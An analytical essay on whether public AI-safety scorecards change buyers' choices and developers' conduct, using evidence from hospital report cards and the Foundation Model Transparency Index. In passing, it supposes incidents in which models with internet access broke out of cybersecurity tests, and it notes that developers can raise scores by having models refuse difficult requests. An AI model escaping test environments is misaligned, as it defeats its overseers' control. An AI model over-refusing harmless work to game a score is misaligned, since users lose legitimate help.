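Axios published probably the best short account of the July edition. It led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. That finding was a better lead than the ranking because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies, and it doesn't depend on small differences between scores. 민 led with the same finding and added the institute's concern that such changes put pressure on other companies to lower their standards.

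Krishan, who interviewed the researcher in charge of gathering the evidence, reported how the four companies' actions differed. OpenAI and Anthropic made their pledges depend on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta removed theirs entirely.

Axios was also the only outlet in the sample to describe the panel's leanings. It noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Readers can use this information to interpret the grades, though it doesn't make the grades wrong. For example, a panel with different priorities might have graded existential safety less harshly but still ranked the companies in much the same order.

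eWeek was the clearest about what the index can't show. It told readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and that a good mark for disclosure or governance does not reveal how a model will resist attacks in a particular deployment. It was also the only outlet to mention a second assessment, in which researchers at UC Berkeley had compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a list of recommended practices in April 2026. eWeek had a month to prepare its article, but Axios managed to explain the method, the missing survey responses and Mistral's objection in a short news story.

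Despite the article's opening, Krishan is the most careful about the apparent pattern by country. The top four companies are American, and the Chinese developers are all in the lower places. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Krishan that the leading three might be ahead because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have worked on the problem longest. He declined to guess which, and readers cannot tell from the index.

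### One death against a table of death rates

Accurate reporting may matter less to a developer than which kind of story reaches the public. *Death and Reputation* (Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard, 1997) studied how patient numbers at American hospitals responded to the federal government's published death rates and to press reports of single, unexpected deaths. The official rates had very little effect, but patient numbers fell considerably more after a press report of one death.

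Statistically, the official rates deserved more weight than a single death, because they covered large numbers of patients, despite their faults. But a story about one patient is much easier to understand and remember than a ratio of observed to expected deaths, and a local newspaper can tell it without explaining any method. The study could not assign bad publicity at random, so some of the hospitals in the news may have been losing patients for other reasons.

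If AI customers behave similarly, the attack on Hugging Face could lose OpenAI more business than a fall in its grade from C+ to C. Companies would also lose business by being open about breaches, as Anthropic may have done in the weeks when its breaches were in the news and Google's were still secret.

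## Whether buyers see, understand and use the grades

News of a breach can reach customers who weren't looking for it, but a grade affects a purchase only if the buyer knows it exists, understands it, thinks it relevant, has another supplier to choose and acts on it. If half the buyers who reached each of these five steps got past it, only about 3% would end up using the grade.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from health care, particularly from the death rates for heart surgery that New York and Pennsylvania publish.

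### Awareness

Since 1992, Pennsylvania has published a guide with risk-adjusted death rates for every hospital and surgeon performing bypass operations. In *Use of Public Performance Reports*, Schneider and Epstein (1998) describe telephone interviews with 474 patients who had undergone a bypass in the previous year at one of four hospitals in the guide.

| Patients who | Number | Share of the 474 |
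|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the guide | 93 | 20% |
| Had heard of it before surgery | 56 | 12% |
| Said its ratings had a moderate or major influence on their choice | 11 | 2% |
| Said this and could state a rating correctly | 4 | 0.8% |

After the interviewers described the guide, 58% of the patients said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if theirs had a higher death rate than expected. Their answers to this hypothetical question are a poor indication of what they had just done in a real situation.

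Doctors were far more likely to know about the ratings. When Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995, 82% of the cardiologists and all the surgeons knew of the guide. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) found that 94% of New York cardiologists knew of that state's reports by 2011.

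### Understanding and trust

Doctors can find a report easy to read and still doubt its accuracy. In *Public Release of Cardiac-Surgery Outcomes Data in New York*, a survey of 450 cardiologists, 94% found the state's report easy to read, but a third thought it was not at all accurate in capturing differences between surgeons. Most Pennsylvania doctors complained that their state's guide measured only deaths (78%) and adjusted inadequately for patients' risks (79%), and about half distrusted the data that hospitals and surgeons supplied.

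Simpler presentation may help the public. Two randomised trials tested this by giving some users of a pregnancy app information on nearby hospitals' caesarean rates.

The first, *Does Comparing Cesarean Delivery Rates Influence Women's Choice of Obstetric Hospital?* (2019), enrolled 18,293 women. All of them saw an article about caesarean rates, and half also got a tool that listed the rates of the ten nearest hospitals, coloured green or red according to whether they met a national target. Of the women with the tool who answered a survey, 44.5% said they had looked at caesarean rates when choosing a hospital, compared with 33.9% of those without it. But women with the tool were no more likely to choose a hospital that met the target (6.8%, compared with 7.0% of the others). Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted everyone who didn't report a hospital as not having chosen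 one that met the target.

The second trial, *Impact of an educational program and decision tool*, replaced the rates with one to five stars and added short lessons on why the stars mattered. Among the 10% of participants who named a hospital during pregnancy, those offered the stars chose hospitals averaging 2.61 stars, compared with 2.24 for the control group. Among those who reported where they gave birth, the averages were closer, at 2.30 and 2.19, and 31.4% of each group had a caesarean.

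The larger gap may be partly an artefact, because women in the first group named their hospital through the same tool that showed them the star ratings. Some may have picked a well-rated hospital on the screen without having decided to go there. Although the tool was free and available on their own phones, 83% of those offered it never used it.

Simplifying a score can also make buyers respond to differences that don't matter. *Start Spreading the News* (Dranove and Sfekas, 2008) summarises a study by Pope of US News and World Report's hospital rankings. Pope found that changes in rank affected patients' choices even after allowing for the underlying quality score. If AI buyers react to letter grades in the same way, OpenAI could have lost customers when its grade fell from C+ to C, even though its score had barely changed.

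### Relevance to the purchase

Buyers may reasonably ignore a grade for something they aren't choosing. Gourevitch, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *How do pregnant women use quality measures when choosing their obstetric provider?*, surveyed 6,141 women and found that 73% cared more about their choice of obstetrician or midwife than about their choice of hospital. These women can't tell from a hospital's caesarean rate which obstetrician to choose. Even after the lessons in the second trial, only 38.5% of the women who answered thought their hospital would affect their own chance of a caesarean.

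People may also care about a different kind of quality. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment in Michigan that encouraged people to use reports on family doctors. Those people chose doctors with better satisfaction scores, but not significantly better clinical scores.

A company grade may not cover the product an AI buyer is choosing or the subject they care about. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) scored the privacy practices of five coding assistants using documents from mid-2025. Google's Gemini came first with 89 out of 100 and OpenAI's models came last with 68, although the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI above Google DeepMind. The privacy ranking is more relevant to a software firm worried about its source code.

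Even that ranking may matter less than the type of subscription. AL-Maamari found that business subscriptions consistently had stronger protections than consumer ones, often including a contractual promise not to train on the customer's data. AL-Maamari also recommended that organizations that put privacy first choose a tool that asks permission before training on users' data. At the time, only Claude did this for all its users, and Anthropic changed that policy within months.

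### Ability to switch

Heart patients often have little time to choose a hospital and limited awareness of others within reach. Schneider and Epstein identified both as important barriers to using the guide.

People who believe they have no alternative may not look at comparisons. In *Citizen perspectives on the use of publicly reported primary care performance information*, participants in three Canadian provinces saw a lack of choice as a major barrier to using comparisons of family doctors, even though almost all of them had a doctor and the supply of doctors differed considerably between the provinces.

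In the second caesarean trial, the stars had a larger effect where more hospitals within ten miles had at least three stars. They raised the average rating of the chosen hospital by 0.31 where there was no such hospital, 0.36 where there was one and 0.44 where there were several. But lack of choice can't fully explain why people ignore ratings, because the first trial found no effect even among women who had both a good hospital and a worse or unrated one nearby.

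*Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share* compares treatments that give patients different amounts of choice. Better-scoring hospitals had larger market shares for hip and knee replacements, which patients can plan, and to a lesser extent for heart attacks, but not for bypass surgery, which fewer hospitals offer. This fits the idea that ratings matter more when people can choose. But heart attack patients can rarely choose their hospital, so the link for them suggests another cause, possibly that larger hospitals get better results.

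AI buyers' freedom to choose a model will vary just as much. A programmer can often change models in a few minutes, but a firm whose assistant comes bundled with its office software might have to replace that software to change the model.

### What happened to patient numbers

The best test of whether buyers use a scorecard is where they go after it is published. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, applied this test to New York's heart surgery reports from 1991 to 1999. The average hospital performed about 50 bypass operations a month. Hospitals that the state identified as having high mortality for the first time performed about five fewer a month for the next year, a fall of 10%. They lost mainly healthier patients, which suggests that patients with more time to choose, or their doctors, were going elsewhere. Hospitals identified as having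 low mortality did not gain a significant number of patients.

The loss was statistically significant only in the first year. Estimates for later periods were still between three and seven fewer operations a month, but they were too imprecise to show whether the patients had come back. Cutler and colleagues also couldn't rule out that surgeons at those hospitals had chosen to operate less.

Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, found no link between performance and later changes in market share. Their data covered 31 hospitals from 1989 to 2002, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*. This need not contradict Cutler and colleagues, because a public warning may drive some patients away from a few hospitals while ordinary differences in performance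 have no visible effect.

Jha and Epstein also found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. The reports predicted this well even though New York's data was several years old when it was released. Buyers can therefore ignore a scorecard that would have helped them, so low use doesn't show that a scorecard is invalid.

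Dranove and Sfekas offer one explanation for the weak response, which is that many ratings tell people what they already believe. In their model, a patient combines an earlier belief about a hospital with its published score:

updated belief = λ × earlier belief + (1 − λ) × published score

λ = precision of earlier belief ÷ (precision of earlier belief + precision of published score)

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is higher when the likely error is smaller. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer deserves 3.0 on a four-point scale and then sees a published score of 2.0. If the buyer considers the score as reliable as their own estimate, λ is 0.5 and the updated belief is 2.5. If the buyer thinks the score's typical error is twice that of their own estimate, λ is 0.8 and the updated belief is 2.8. A buyer who already expected 2.0 keeps the same estimate.

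To test the model, Dranove and Sfekas inferred patients' beliefs about 18 hospitals in the New York City area from where patients went in 1989 and 1990, then examined choices in 1991, after the first report. Scores alone did not predict changes in market share, but hospitals that scored worse than patients had believed lost patients. Hospitals that scored better than believed gained none. The inferred beliefs are a rough measure, since people also choose hospitals for reasons unrelated to the safety of heart surgery.

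Employees choosing health insurance seem to respond similarly. AHRQ's *Employees use comparison data on health plans to avoid poorly rated plans* describes a large company whose staff tended to avoid plans with many below-average ratings once they could see the ratings. If AI buyers behave this way, a developer will lose more business from an F than it would gain from a C+, and the F will matter most for a developer that buyers had trusted.

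Systematic reviews disagree about how often publishing performance data changes people's choices. Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of public release of performance data*, reviewed 12 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They concluded that publication may make little or no difference to which services patients use in the long term, but rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

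Prang and colleagues, who searched until April 2020 and accepted more kinds of study, are more optimistic. They found positive effects on selection in five of ten studies and called this moderate evidence, although their own definition of "moderate" requires more than half. Some of the five were only partly positive. In a Dutch trial, for example, family doctors sent slightly more breast cancer patients to better-scoring hospitals but did not change their referrals for cataracts or for hip and knee replacements.

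### Why professional buyers might differ

A company buying AI usually has longer to decide than a heart patient, and unlike the patient, it can ask suppliers for unpublished test results and put conditions in a contract. A large firm may be buying for thousands of users, so an employee can justify spending a week reading scorecards. But the people choosing the system may not be the ones a bad system harms, and they can compare prices more easily than safety.

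Employers who buy health insurance are a reasonable comparison for AI buyers. *Most employers review but do not use quality data* reports interviews with executives at 609 American employers in 2005 and 2006. When choosing a plan, 65% looked at data on its quality, but only 17% used the data to negotiate bonuses or penalties. Price and the area a plan covered drove 85% of decisions.

An earlier survey, reported in the trade magazine Managed Care, found even less use. In the late 1990s, only 6% of employers with at least 200 workers used the standard quality data to select plans, and 9% required accreditation. Looking at the data is a much weaker test than using it to select a plan, so the rise from 6% to 65% doesn't show that employers had become more interested. However, Managed Care's *Health Care Report Cards* repeats a claim by the plans' accreditor that some plans with poor results had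 lost important customers. The claim may be true, but the accreditor had an interest in showing that its ratings mattered.

The evidence on whether public reporting affects insurers' contracts with surgeons is mixed, and much of it comes from the same research group. Cutler and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Mukamel and others as suggesting that New York's reports had not affected these contracts. Prang and colleagues cite a 2002 study, also led by Mukamel, in which surgeons with higher death rates than expected were less likely to get a contract. The Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005) accepts the later result and adds that the death rates also influenced surgeons' market shares. The Cochrane review found no eligible evidence on how purchasers choose services.

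Cardiologists who refer patients are professional choosers too, and they have the expertise that many buyers lack. In Pennsylvania, 87% of them said that the guide had little or no influence on their recommendations. Of the 317 cardiologists in New York whose responses Newswise's *Study shows cardiac surgeon report cards do not influence referrals* (2013) describes, 25% reported a moderate or substantial influence, and 71% had not discussed the report with any patient. (A quarter is not many, but the headline's "do not influence" goes too far.)

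Expertise may even make people rely less on ratings. A cardiologist who has worked with a surgeon for ten years already has a firm opinion, so λ is close to 1. Few AI buyers know a developer that well, which is perhaps the best reason to expect them to give published scores more weight than the cardiologist does.

### What AI buyers are known to do

Publishers of AI scorecards hope that buyers will use them. Artificial Analysis wants its Safety Index to help decision-makers choose models for particular uses. It launched the index with a list of risks for businesses, drawn up with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners, that covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias and how AI interacts with people. FAR.AI would like governments to make its minimum standard a condition of purchase. eWeek advises procurement teams to ask for current test results, independent testing where available,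 incident response plans, and an explanation of any important change to a developer's safety commitments.

These are aims, proposals and advice, not records of buyers using the grades. Neither Artificial Analysis' launch article nor eWeek's article describes a customer that chose or dropped a supplier because of a score, and AL-Maamari did not study whether buyers used the privacy ranking. The one customer decision that AL-Maamari mentions, Samsung's ban on ChatGPT, was a response to leaks of confidential code rather than to a score.

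Good evidence that buyers use the grades would be a tender that requires a minimum score, a contract that changes the price if a grade falls, or a record of which bidder won and why. A survey of procurement managers would not be enough, because respondents may say that they consult safety ratings even if a rating has never changed their decisions, as the first caesarean trial suggests. Researchers could also compare the sales of developers just above and just below a grade boundary. But the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies, so too few would be near any boundary for researchers to learn much from one edition.

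Insurers and investors would need different information from the same scorecards. To price a policy covering losses from a customer's AI system, an insurer has to estimate:

expected loss = incidents per use × amount of use × average loss per incident

A letter grade provides none of these three numbers. An insurer could still use grades to sort applicants if poorly graded systems produced more claims, but it would need several years of claims to find out. Investors have a further reason to care about grades, because they can lose money if customers leave. The New York results suggest that investors should worry more about an unexpected bad grade than about small differences between good ones.

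### A hospital chooses a model for patient messages

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft replies to messages patients send through its website. A nurse will read each draft and then send, edit or discard it. The hospital has shortlisted two suppliers and run its own test. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's overall safety grade | C+ | D+ |
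| Refusal score, out of 100 | 92 | 84 |
| Known incidents in the past year | 3 | 0 |
| Urgent messages missed, out of 600 | 12 | 3 |

**The company grade** suggests that A's developer has better policies and discloses more, which would be useful if something went wrong. The hospital should look at the grades for governance and information sharing instead of the total, because the total also counts plans for controlling highly advanced AI, which have little bearing on a system that drafts messages. The grade doesn't measure how accurate the drafts are.

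The refusal score is less relevant to the hospital than it looks. A high score on an index like Artificial Analysis' means that a model usually refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. But if a patient asks about ways to commit suicide, the hospital needs the system to alert a clinician at once. A draft that only declined to help would pass the refusal test without alerting anyone. The index also leaves out privacy. And the hospital may get its model through its patient-records supplier, with different instructions and filters from those in the test.

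The incident count should hardly affect the hospital's choice. If A's three incidents happened when models with internet access broke out of cybersecurity tests, they are weak evidence of how a system that can only write drafts would behave. B's count may be zero because its developer never checked. The hospital would learn more by asking both developers how they look for incidents and how soon they would tell a customer about one.

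For its own test, the hospital collected 600 old messages that its clinicians agreed needed a same-day response, removed the patients' details and ran the messages through each complete system. A failed to mark 12 as urgent and B failed to mark 3. If the two systems were equally good and each miss were independent, 15 misses would split at least this unevenly only about 3.5% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that B is better at the task the hospital cares about.

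Missing only three in 600 doesn't make B safe, because its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. If 2,000 urgent messages arrive in a year, B might miss as few as 2 or as many as 29.

The result also depends on how many of the model's mistakes nurses catch. At the rates in the test, A would miss 40 urgent messages a year and B would miss 10. If nurses caught 80% of these, 8 of A's mistakes and 2 of B's would get past them. But if nurses came to trust B's better drafts and caught only 20% of its mistakes, 8 of B's mistakes would get past them too, and the hospital would lose the benefit of the better model. The hospital therefore needs a trial with nurses working at their normal speed, and it should compare the results with how many urgent messages nurses miss without AI.

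The hospital should also check for wrong doses, poor replies in the languages its patients use, and details from one patient's record appearing in a reply to another patient. It should test whether the system follows instructions hidden in a message or an attachment.

If B still does better, its developer's D+ is a reason to negotiate a stricter contract that requires advance notice of any change to the model and lets the hospital leave if the new version does worse. With that notice, the hospital can rerun the tests before nurses start using the new version.

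## How developers and other rated organisations respond

A grade can change the organisation that receives it even if no buyer acts on it. It may embarrass a chief executive or give safety staff an argument for a bigger budget.

A developer's score for handling incidents can rise in four ways. The company may get better at preventing them, write down procedures it already follows, stop taking the customers whose work most often goes wrong, or stop reporting some of its incidents. The scorecard would show the same improvement in all four cases. Better documentation can still help outsiders, and turning work down is sensible if a system isn't safe enough for it, but only better prevention is sure to make the system safer.

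### Improvement with and without publication

An experiment in Wisconsin comes closest to isolating the effect of publication. An employers' group published ratings of the hospitals in its area. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler then randomly assigned other hospitals in the state to get either a similar report privately or no report. In 2003 they reported that hospitals with published ratings had started more work to improve care than the other two groups, particularly where their ratings were low. A 2005 follow-up found that the publicly rated hospitals had also improved more in their obstetrics results, although their market share had not changed.

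The private reports contained the same kind of information but had less effect, so managers were probably responding to the threat to their reputation. The evidence is limited because the hospitals with published ratings were simply the ones in the employers' area, and because the first study relied on hospitals' own accounts of what they were doing.

Comparison groups matter because low scorers tend to improve even when their scores aren't published. A hospital that scored badly partly through bad luck will usually do better next time.

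The estimated effect of New York's heart surgery reports depends on the comparison used. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen steeply since the programme began. Three years later, William Ghali and colleagues found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which did not publish such results at the time, so surgery was evidently getting safer without report cards too. In 1998 Eric Peterson and colleagues found that death rates among older patients had fallen faster in New York than nationally. Publication, or the improvement work that came with it, may therefore have helped, but by much less than the fall within New York suggests. New York's crude death rate also fell less than its adjusted rate, which could mean that patients had become sicker or that surgeons had started recording more of patients' risk factors.

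### Turning away risky cases

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Ninety have a 1% chance of dying from an operation and ten have a 20% chance. If the surgeon operates on all of them, an average of 2.9 will die. If the surgeon refuses the ten high-risk patients, the death rate among those who have surgery drops from 2.9% to 1%. But if each of the ten has a 30% chance of dying without surgery, average deaths among all 100 rise from 2.9 to 3.9.

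Perfect risk adjustment would remove the reason to refuse, because the expected death count would include two among the ten patients. A surgeon who distrusts the adjustment still has a reason to refuse, and most doctors who answered the Pennsylvania survey thought that state's adjustment was inadequate.

In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues looked for this behaviour by comparing older patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in states without report cards. After the report cards came out, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker heart patients had worse outcomes. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. The main objection to the study is that it relied on insurance records, which describe illness poorly. Peterson and colleagues also found no sign that older New Yorkers were losing access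 to bypass surgery or leaving the state for it more often.

Stronger evidence of avoidance comes from angioplasty, a procedure for opening blocked arteries. In 2012 Karen Joynt and colleagues compared heart attack patients in three states that published death rates for the procedure with patients in nearby states that didn't. Patients in the reporting states were less likely to get it, and the difference was particularly large among the sickest. In Massachusetts the difference appeared only after reporting began. Overall death rates among heart attack patients were about the same in both groups of states. Doctors may have been withholding procedures that wouldn't have helped, or the harm to some patients may have cancelled out the benefit to others.

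An AI developer can avoid risky cases by making a model refuse difficult requests, which is why some tests also count refusals of harmless ones. It can also leave a risk out of its safety framework, and then it can't exceed the framework's limits for that risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta's framework because it "narrows what counts as in-scope risk".

### Ratings based on self-reported data

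The US government gives nursing homes one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. When the system began in 2008, the homes supplied the data on staffing and health. Their ratings on these two measures then rose much faster than their inspection ratings. Some homes may have hired more nurses, but later research found that many had failed to report serious falls for which Medicare had paid hospital bills. The government has since switched to payroll records for staffing, which are harder to falsify.

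Nursing homes that under-report falls look safer than honest ones, so a home can be rated lower for keeping good records. AI scorecards could create the same problem. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Its survey would not detect a careful lie, though there is no public evidence that a company has told one.

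Restaurant hygiene grades show why researchers, as well as publishers, should be cautious about claiming that public grading works. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grades in 1998. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen compared with the rest of California. For years this was one of the best-known successes of public grading. Daniel Ho and colleagues later re-examined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before grading started. Once they allowed for the outbreak, they could no longer detect a benefit from the grades.

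The rise in inspection scores doesn't prove that restaurants became cleaner either. Inspectors may also have become more generous to restaurants just short of an A because the grade now hung in the window, which would have inflated the scores.

### Goodhart's law

These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original point, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

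A score depends on more than the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a developer can gain ten points on a scorecard with 100 days of engineering or five days of writing. Before anyone publishes grades, companies have little reason to write for the grader, so differences in the score may mostly reflect engineering. After publication, a company with 20 days to spare can gain 40 points by writing or two by engineering. The average score will probably rise, and scores will become a less reliable guide to which company has the better engineers.

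Goodhart's law applies more strongly to some indicators than to others. A company can write a whistleblowing policy in a week and ignore it, but it can earn credit for releasing a model's weights only by releasing them. With indicators of the second kind, a company that aims for the score has to do what the publisher wants.

### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of any AI scorecard that published its method in detail from the start. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. One of its aims, according to the paper that launched it, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), is to encourage these developers to share more information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the latest edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

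| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the evidence | Researchers' search of public information | Developers' own reports | Seven developers' reports and six that the researchers compiled |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted and 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Part of the rise in scores in 2024 came from new disclosure. The indicators stayed the same, and each developer made new information public on an average of 16.6 of them. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, together with other interventions, improves transparency. That seems reasonable, since the companies published much of the information in reports they wrote for the index.

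The publisher of a transparency index wants better documentation, but companies may provide it without changing how they build their models. Several developers gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. This is useful to know, but presumably their practices had not changed.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because four companies were new to the index: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49 instead of 41, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

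The rest of the fall has several possible causes. Five developers from 2024 were no longer in the index. The researchers also made some indicators stricter, because companies had been getting points for disclosures of little use. One indicator, for example, used to accept any clear description of several capabilities, even a partial one. It now requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained the model to improve. Wan and colleagues explain that it isn't useful to learn that a language model can do "text generation". Stricter indicators are a sensible response to Goodhart's law, but they make the new scores hard to compare with the old ones.

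According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than ten each. IBM and Writer gained. The 2025 indicators were stricter, but they applied to all nine companies, so they can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two. Some companies seem to have become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its 2024 model but not its 2025 model. Rescoring the 2024 reports with the 2025 indicators would show how much of each company's fall came from the change in indicators.

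The share of companies that supplied a report also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the researchers contacted in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. Microsoft supplied one in 2024 but declined in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The second excuse is weak, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

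The index still included some companies that refused to take part. The researchers compiled reports on six important companies that hadn't supplied their own, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both supplied reports in 2024. Anthropic's score fell by only five points, so not supplying a report can't fully explain Mistral's 37-point fall.

Companies can also raise their scores by talking to the graders. Wan and colleagues sent every company a draft of its scores, and companies then clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. This raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of the changes corrected the researchers' mistakes, and others added information that had not been public. A company that sends a well-informed employee to argue its case will still probably score higher than an equally open company that doesn't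 reply.

The best evidence that the index changed what companies disclose concerns the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies scored zero on this at the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed the measures they use to prevent theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect. But Wan and colleagues were in contact with the companies at the time, so they were well placed to see what companies disclosed in response.

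Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. This explanation fits the evidence from hospitals and health plans that bad ratings affect choices more than good ones, but it doesn't account for xAI, which tied for last.

### Surveys, policies and Meta's rise

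The Future of Life Institute also points to participation as a sign of influence. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious stake in the survey having an impact, and outsiders can't check what companies discuss internally.

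The trend has also stalled, because the number of companies that answered in July was no higher than Cumming had announced in December.

The survey has made some new information public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind have given details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The institute publishes the answers, so employees and journalists can now hold the companies to them. However, reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not handled whistleblowers in line with their policies. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on some later stages of the process, such as standards for investigating a complaint. A company could fill these gaps in its written policy to get a better grade without changing its culture.

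Meta rose from sixth place in December to fourth in July only because xAI and Z.ai, the two companies just above it, both fell below 0.9. Its December score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July.

The reviewers saw some progress at Meta, including a more detailed framework, more internal and external testing, and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. These may be real improvements, and some of them take more work than writing a new policy document. But the institute connects the new and updated frameworks at Meta and four other companies with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Meta might therefore have written much the same framework even if nobody had graded it.

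The other seven companies graded in both editions all got lower scores in July than in December. The average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The panel and the indicators had changed slightly, and the top three barely moved, so this isn't strong evidence that practices got worse. It does mean that the index offers no sign of general improvement over those months. (A company may also need to do more each year just to keep its grade, if reviewers expect more safety work from companies with more powerful models.)

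### Pledges that weakened under scrutiny

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause development while several organisations were scoring them, so public grading does not reliably strengthen safety commitments.

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks in detail and found that many smaller commitments had also weakened. Each change in the table lowered the company's marks on at least one of the researchers' criteria.

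| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It may show outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | Names three internal councils | Mentions an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research | Refers only to "historical rates" |
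| Google DeepMind | Does not use competitors' risk to justify releasing a model | Allows this if its model adds only a little to the risk |

Companies can have good reasons for revising a framework. They may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or may have simplified a public document without changing what staff do. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a clear explanation of its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they had such reasons. Anthropic did publish extensive reasons for giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally, so critics could at least dispute those reasons.

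Part of the explanation may be that a company's score falls so little when it weakens a promise. If all the institute's reviewers had lowered Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks by a full letter for weakening its promise to pause, its total would have dropped by about 0.17 points. Its total actually dropped by 0.01 between December and July, and it kept the highest grade for frameworks, although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A company that paused could lose its lead over competitors, so a small drop in its score was unlikely to change its mind.

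The law may also discourage firm promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A scorecard that rewards firm language gives them a reason to write "will", but probably a much weaker one than the threat of a fine.

Some of the companies themselves cite competition as the reason. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against competitors, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, has replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Both points are right, which suggests that grading companies one at a time can't solve the problem. In 2026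 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. None of them offered to go first, and the support depended on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

The same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. The institute had no indicator for military use until July 2026, so earlier editions of its scorecard gave the companies little reason to keep the bans. Still, government demand is a much more likely cause of the reversals than the missing indicator.

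### What would have happened anyway

Scorecards may have had an effect even though the companies weakened their pledges. Without scorecards, the companies might have weakened them sooner or further, and fewer people would have noticed. Axios based its lead story on reviewers' criticism of the pledges.

New safety policies don't prove that scorecards worked, because companies had other reasons to write them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, where companies had promised governments that they would. European and Californian law then began to require similar documents, and journalists, employees and large customers were asking for more information over the same period. A scorecard that graded frameworks during those years would have recorded improvement even if it had not influenced any company.

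Scorecards may influence developers partly through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the 2023 transparency index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. If so, comparing graded companies with ungraded ones would understate the index's effect, because a law applies to both.

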